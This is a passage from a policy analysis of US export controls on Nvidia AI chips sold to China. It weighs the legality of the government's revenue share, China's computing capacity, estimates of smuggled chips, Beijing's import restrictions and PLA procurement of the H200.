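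The administration has moved faster on remote access. A new interim rule requires exporters, with exceptions, to get licenses for AI chips they know will go to data centers, anywhere in the world, that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licenses for exports to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, which the government considers likely smuggling routes. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but its text unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, according to Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*. He welcomes the rule but warns that Beijing may retaliate, perhaps by restricting rare earths.

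### The government's share

The government's share of the revenue has critics on both sides of the dispute over the sales. ITIF supports the sales but opposes the share, while Burnham opposes both and would object to the sales even if the government took nothing.

William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls in the 1990s, set out the legal problems with the original 15 percent share in CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*. The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for an export license. The government could reply that many of the chips go to China from Taiwan without ever leaving an American state, or that it is taking a share of revenue rather than taxing exports. Reinsch thought the courts would probably reject the second argument. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax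 on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the services used, and a percentage of sales has the same weakness.

Under the H200 arrangement, Nvidia pays an import tariff instead of an open charge on exports. But the arrangement also brings the chips into the United States, so they are then exported from an American state. A challenger would have to persuade a court that a tariff on chips stopping for inspection on their way to China is really an export tax.

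*Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, answered questions from congressional investigators under oath on December 2, 2026, including some about the government's expected share. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Teter had considered the H20 share illegal and that Nvidia used a workaround for the H200, according to *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (EconoTimes, 2026). This is a political opponent's account of a lawyer's opinion, but if accurate, it would help explain why Nvidia's filings mention the government's expectation of a share but no payment.

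No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement. One reason may be standing, the requirement that a plaintiff has been harmed. The obvious plaintiffs, Nvidia and AMD, agreed to the terms and want the licenses. The bills before Congress deal with licensing, tracking and equipment, and none seems to address the fee. In November, leading Democrats on the two congressional tax committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

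Critics also object to the incentive the fee creates. Reinsch, like Burnham, called it "pay to play", and warned that companies would learn to buy the rules they wanted. American Action Forum's *Trump’s Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China* argues that there could be good reasons to allow H20 sales, but that charging a fee suggests officials either had exaggerated the danger or were willing to ignore it for gain. Lawmakers might later dismiss a real warning as a result. The White House has replied that raising revenue and protecting security are compatible.

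The security decision and the government's share can be kept separate if officials first decide that a sale is safe and only then set a price. The timing gives the White House some support, because Nvidia announced in July 2025 that it would get H20 licenses, and the government's 15 percent share became public in August. The money has also been too little to tempt a government, at about $9 million for the H20 even if Nvidia paid in full. The more serious objection is the damage to trust, since outsiders cannot tell whether officials approved a sale because it was safe or because the company agreed to pay.

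ITIF argues that the fee works against the purpose of the sales. Nvidia could absorb the fee and have less to spend on research, or pass it on and make Huawei's chips more competitive. To keep the same income after giving up 25 percent of its revenue on each chip, Nvidia would have to raise the price by a third. ITIF wants Washington to drop the fee and use its trade talks to press Beijing to let the chips in.

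## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Burnham and supporters of the sales disagree about how much American chips add to China's computing power, whether sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and how much the PLA gains. Each point has a fair amount of evidence, though little of it comes from the companies and governments that know the most.

### How much computing power the chips add

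With the 70-gigabyte model described earlier, memory bandwidth limits the H20 to 57 tokens per second and the H100 to 48. Huawei's 910C, with a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, would reach 46 in theory, but it probably does worse in practice. IFP cites reports that it runs inference at about 60 percent of the H100's speed, which would make the H20 about twice as fast as the best Chinese chip.

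These limits apply to one chip handling one request at a time. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the H20 needs 0.47 milliseconds of arithmetic for each user's next token. It can serve about 37 users in the 17.5 milliseconds it takes to read the model once, and beyond that it slows down. The H100 needs 0.07 milliseconds per user, so it overtakes the H20 at about 44 users and at full load could generate nearly seven times as many tokens. It would be hard to reach that load on a single H100, because every conversation also takes up memory and the model leaves only 10 gigabytes free, compared with 26 on the H20. Operators usually solve this by spreading a model over several chips.

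Burnham puts the H200 at nearly six times the H20, a little below the TPP ratio of 6.7. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives a ratio of 13, comparing 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H200 with 296 for the H20. The H200 figure appears to be its speed in sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero and Nvidia counts its speed as doubled. The H20 figure is its ordinary speed. Doubling it in the same way gives 592, and the ratio is again 6.7.

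The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by the spring of 2025 equal about 194,000 H200s in arithmetic performance but nearly 1.1 million in memory bandwidth. Most estimates of Chinese supply are based on arithmetic performance, so they understate how much the H20 would have added to China's capacity for inference, which was Burnham's main worry about the chip.

By that count, Chinese production is small. CFR's central case assumed that Huawei would make a million AI chips in 2026. Even two million would have only about 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. Huawei's own plans showed that its 2026 chips would have less processing power than the 910C, and that it would have no chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank,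 put China's 2026 production at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. This rough figure is the average of two forecasts that work out at about 230,000 and 555,000. The lower forecast assumes that China stays short of the fast memory that AI chips need.

American rules would allow in far more than that. CNAS estimated that the cap, set at half of US sales, permits about 890,000 H200-equivalents. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put the limit at up to a million chips, or about four times Chinese production.

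Actual sales have been much smaller, but larger than the summer's reports suggested. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. IFP reports that Nvidia offered Chinese buyers the H200 at about $27,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, or fewer if the total includes other equipment. Some may be in data centers outside the mainland, where the American licenses reportedly require ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of theirs. The U.S. government's 25 percent share would be about $600 million, far more than its share of the H20 money.

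China's existing stock gives a sense of scale. The research group Epoch AI, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimated that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. That implies a total of roughly 2 million. The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, so the figures are comparable:

| | H200-equivalents, by arithmetic |
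|---|---|
| China's stock at the end of 2025, implied by Epoch AI | about 2 million |
| Exports permitted by the US cap (CNAS) | 890,000 |
| Smuggled by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000 |
| Chinese production in 2026 (CNAS) | 390,000 |
| The H20 orders of early 2025 | 194,000 |
| Licensed sales, August to October 2026 | up to about 89,000 |

The licensed sales would add less than 5 percent to China's stock, which fits the prediction in Burnham's National Interest essay that the deal would not fundamentally change China's computing power. The sales could still matter to the buyers, since 89,000 H200s installed together would have about a third of the capacity of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which CFR called the largest data center operating in December 2025.

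Chinese labs seem to be short of computing power for inference as well as training. An Asia Society commentary reports that the developer Zhipu AI had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of their earlier daily level after demand overwhelmed its servers, and that DeepSeek's service often slows down. Burnham and Kershner's July brief lacked this evidence. But American companies are short of computing power too. IFP quotes Microsoft executives as saying in January 2026 that demand for their cloud chips exceeded supply, so Zhipu's cap alone does not show that export controls are to blame. Statements from the labs are better evidence. DeepSeek's chief executive said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips.

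Despite the shortage, Chinese labs have produced globally competitive models with far less computing power than American labs have, according to the Asia Society commentary, which argues for tighter controls. DeepSeek's R1 model of early 2025 rivaled leading American systems at a fraction of the training cost, and Chinese models now account for nearly 30 percent of open-source AI use worldwide. This is a problem for Burnham, because chip restrictions have not kept China from competing on quality. It is weaker evidence that China can do without American chips, since DeepSeek trained R1 largely on Nvidia's, according to IFP. Bresnick notes that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in third countries, and smuggled chips presumably help too. Zhipu built a good model but lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted to use it. Bresnick says Zhipu has trained one model on Chinese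 chips, which casts some doubt on the July brief's claim that Chinese chips could not train leading models.

Sales can also narrow the American lead by reducing American supply. The H200 and Nvidia's newer B200 use the same type of memory, which is scarce. IFP calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, and that the United States would then lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained. This applies to newly made chips. IFP found only weak evidence that selling H200s already in stock would deprive American customers.

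The evidence on this question mostly supports Burnham. The H200 is much better than any chip China makes in large numbers, and ITIF's claim of a Chinese surplus looks wrong. It is less clear how much harm the sales have done, since the volumes so far are modest. Nvidia's shipment records, with the location of each chip, would resolve most of the uncertainty, and a reliable count of Huawei's finished chips would help with the rest.

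### Dependence, or time to catch up

Beijing has restricted purchases of American chips without banning them outright. According to CNAS, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents in January 2026 that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". ETO reports that Beijing authorized 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance early in the year and considered requiring buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips with each order. Bresnick wrote in June that China had still not approved imports, so any such authorization apparently had little effect by then.

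Bresnick also writes that officials have reportedly told Chinese labs to use domestic chips for inference, while considering H200s for advanced research and development. This could explain why Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, which is mainly good for inference, and later let in some H200s. CFR thought instead that the refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If that were the only reason, Beijing should have welcomed the H200 once Washington offered it. Instead, it held most of them back for at least eight months. Beijing may have been holding out for even better chips, but a real wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains its behavior more simply.

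In the Chinese debate that ETO surveyed, opponents of buying largely accept the American theory that chip sales would make China dependent on American technology. One commentator warned in a People's Daily interview that Nvidia uses its CUDA software to lock in customers. Others feared that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those companies need them. David Sacks and Jensen Huang hope for these same effects. But if Chinese officials expect them too, they have good reason to keep imports small, which would prevent the sales from working as Sacks and Huang intend. The commentators also cite Washington's sudden halt to H20 exports in April 2025 as proof that China cannot rely on an American supplier.

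Chinese companies are far more eager to buy American chips. By January they had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, which would cost more than $54 billion at $27,000 each. Smuggling is further evidence of this demand, because the buyers paid a premium and took a risk to get the chips.

Epoch AI estimated the volume of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips reported missing from legitimate supply chains in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that total for doubtful allegations and scaled it up on the assumption that investigators catch about a quarter of the trade, which gave 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the estimated number of Chinese dealers by the volumes they handle, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

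That range is wide because the detection rate is a guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and because two cases account for most of the alleged chips. One is the allegation that chips are missing from Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, had estimated 452,000, but it started from an earlier CNAS estimate whose method Epoch AI also borrowed, so the agreement between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI is weaker support than it would be if their estimates were independent.

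Even the low end of the range means many Chinese buyers preferred Nvidia's chips when they were supposed to be unavailable. Supporters of the sales can take this as proof that the attachment to Nvidia is real and a legal trade would preserve it. Burnham can take it as proof that China is short of chips and Washington should enforce its rules better. Both readings are reasonable, because demand today does not show what buyers will do once they have a good Chinese alternative. The smuggling counts against one argument for selling, that a ban simply gives the Chinese market to Huawei. During the H20 ban of April to July 2025, smugglers reportedly brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China, and the most popular was Nvidia's B200, which is much better than the H20.

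Those who think the controls have backfired point to Huawei. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that cutting off supply pushes China to develop its own chips more effectively. A later Brookings commentary cites the phone Huawei released in 2023 with a Chinese-made 7-nanometer processor, four years after Washington began cutting Huawei off. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* adds that Chinese companies that used to prefer American chips increasingly design products for Chinese ones. This is a real drawback of the controls, and Burnham discusses it less than any other.

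But a phone processor is much smaller and easier to make than an AI chip, and in December 2025 CFR found that Huawei's AI chips were still at 7 nanometers. According to the Asia Society commentary, the more advanced chips from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cost 40 to 50 percent more to make than those from Taiwan's TSMC, and only about a third as many come out usable. The controls may have made Chinese companies more willing to use domestic chips, but so far they have not made those chips good or plentiful.

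How long China needs to catch up depends on whether it has to match the H200 or Nvidia's best chips. Huawei's plans suggest that a chip better than the H200 will be widely available in 2028. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, has set a goal of more than 70 percent self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain by the same year, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. If both happen, the H200 gives Washington leverage for about two years, which favors Burnham. But Nvidia's best chips are also improving, and CFR expects them to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027. China could stay dependent much longer if Washington kept selling it better chips, but that would give up more of the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

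On balance, the record supports Burnham's view that chip sales will not divert Beijing from self-sufficiency, but it does not rule out that sales could keep individual companies on CUDA for years. Kress said in November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, though she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The halt may show how much Chinese companies depend on CUDA. If ByteDance and Tencent turn to smugglers or rent more Nvidia chips abroad, they depend on it more than Burnham thinks, whereas a move to Huawei's software would mean they never depended on it much.

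### What the PLA gains

The public record contradicts Jensen Huang's repeated claim that the Chinese military is not interested in Nvidia's products. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Bresnick works, examined thousands of PLA procurement documents and found requests for American-designed chips, including some under export controls, for use in military systems. The military also asked for software to identify targets, coordinate drone swarms and help commanders make decisions, and DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the documents.

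The requests show what the military wanted, which may differ from what it got. Many of them were for small sums, which Bresnick takes as a sign that the PLA is trying out many technologies quickly and cheaply. He found no indication that American companies were supplying the chips and thinks distributors probably were. He concedes that some military uses, especially in computer vision, do not need advanced chips.

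Purchase records are stronger evidence. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reported on 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US trade blacklist since 2001. It bought two H200s in October for about $123,000, and its cybersecurity school had signed two seven-month contracts in January, each for access to eight H200s. Beihang University, which also does military research, bought four A800s, an older Nvidia chip.

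Tian (2026), in *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*, treats such purchases as proof that smuggled chips are already strengthening China's military. The purchases do prove that blacklisted institutions can still get the chips. But the quantities are tiny, and the two H200s went to the university's management school. The January contracts, for training and adjusting AI models, are more worrying. They cannot have involved H200s sold under the new policy, because Washington granted the first licenses in February. The October chips might have come from a licensed sale, but the records contain little about their origin. The licensing rules exclude blacklisted institutions in any case.

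The university paid over $61,000 for each H200, more than twice what Nvidia reportedly asked from Chinese buyers. Yet its rental contracts work out at about $1.50 per chip per hour, if the servers ran around the clock. IFP gives a median on-demand price of about $4.00 per hour for an H200 at the end of 2025. A seven-month contract should be cheaper than on-demand access, but the comparison suggests that the controls have made American chips expensive to buy in China but not to rent.

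In December 2025, the Washington think tank American Security Project argued in *Let's Bring Back "Targeted and Precise"* that the H200 matters little to the PLA. It said the chip offers no military capability that China could not get from the American chips it already has, domestic substitutes and clusters of older hardware. It also said that China's armed forces were unlikely to lack chips of this class, and that Beijing would limit imports anyway.

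The argument about supply is flawed because it relies on a SemiAnalysis finding that SMIC can make as many dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, as China needs. Finished AI chips also need memory. CFR cites another SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished AI chips, because it lacked memory. Asking whether the H200 provides a wholly new capability is also too strict a test, since more computing power lets a military run more simulations and process more data even if it could already do some of both.

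The American Security Project makes a stronger case about the PLA's own needs. A country with the equivalent of 2 million H100s can find a few thousand for its military if it wants to, whether or not Nvidia sells it more. Licensed sales therefore probably give the PLA little direct benefit, but they are more likely to help it indirectly. The military can use DeepSeek's models without owning the chips that trained them, and CNAS cites a finding that nearly three-quarters of the organizations winning multiple AI contracts from the PLA were civilian firms with no declared state ownership. Chips sold to a commercial lab could therefore help the military even if every buyer complied with its license.

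The evidence fits Burnham's later statement that American components "partially fueled" the military's AI program better than his earlier one that the PLA was "highly reliant" on them. Nobody outside China has published a count of the American chips the PLA uses, so it is impossible to say how reliant the PLA is on them. Tracing the chips found at military universities back to their first buyers would show whether any came from licensed sales. CNAS suggests requiring chips to report their location, which could flag those that end up at military sites. But this would not reveal who was renting chips remotely, and Northwestern Polytechnical got most of its H200s by renting.
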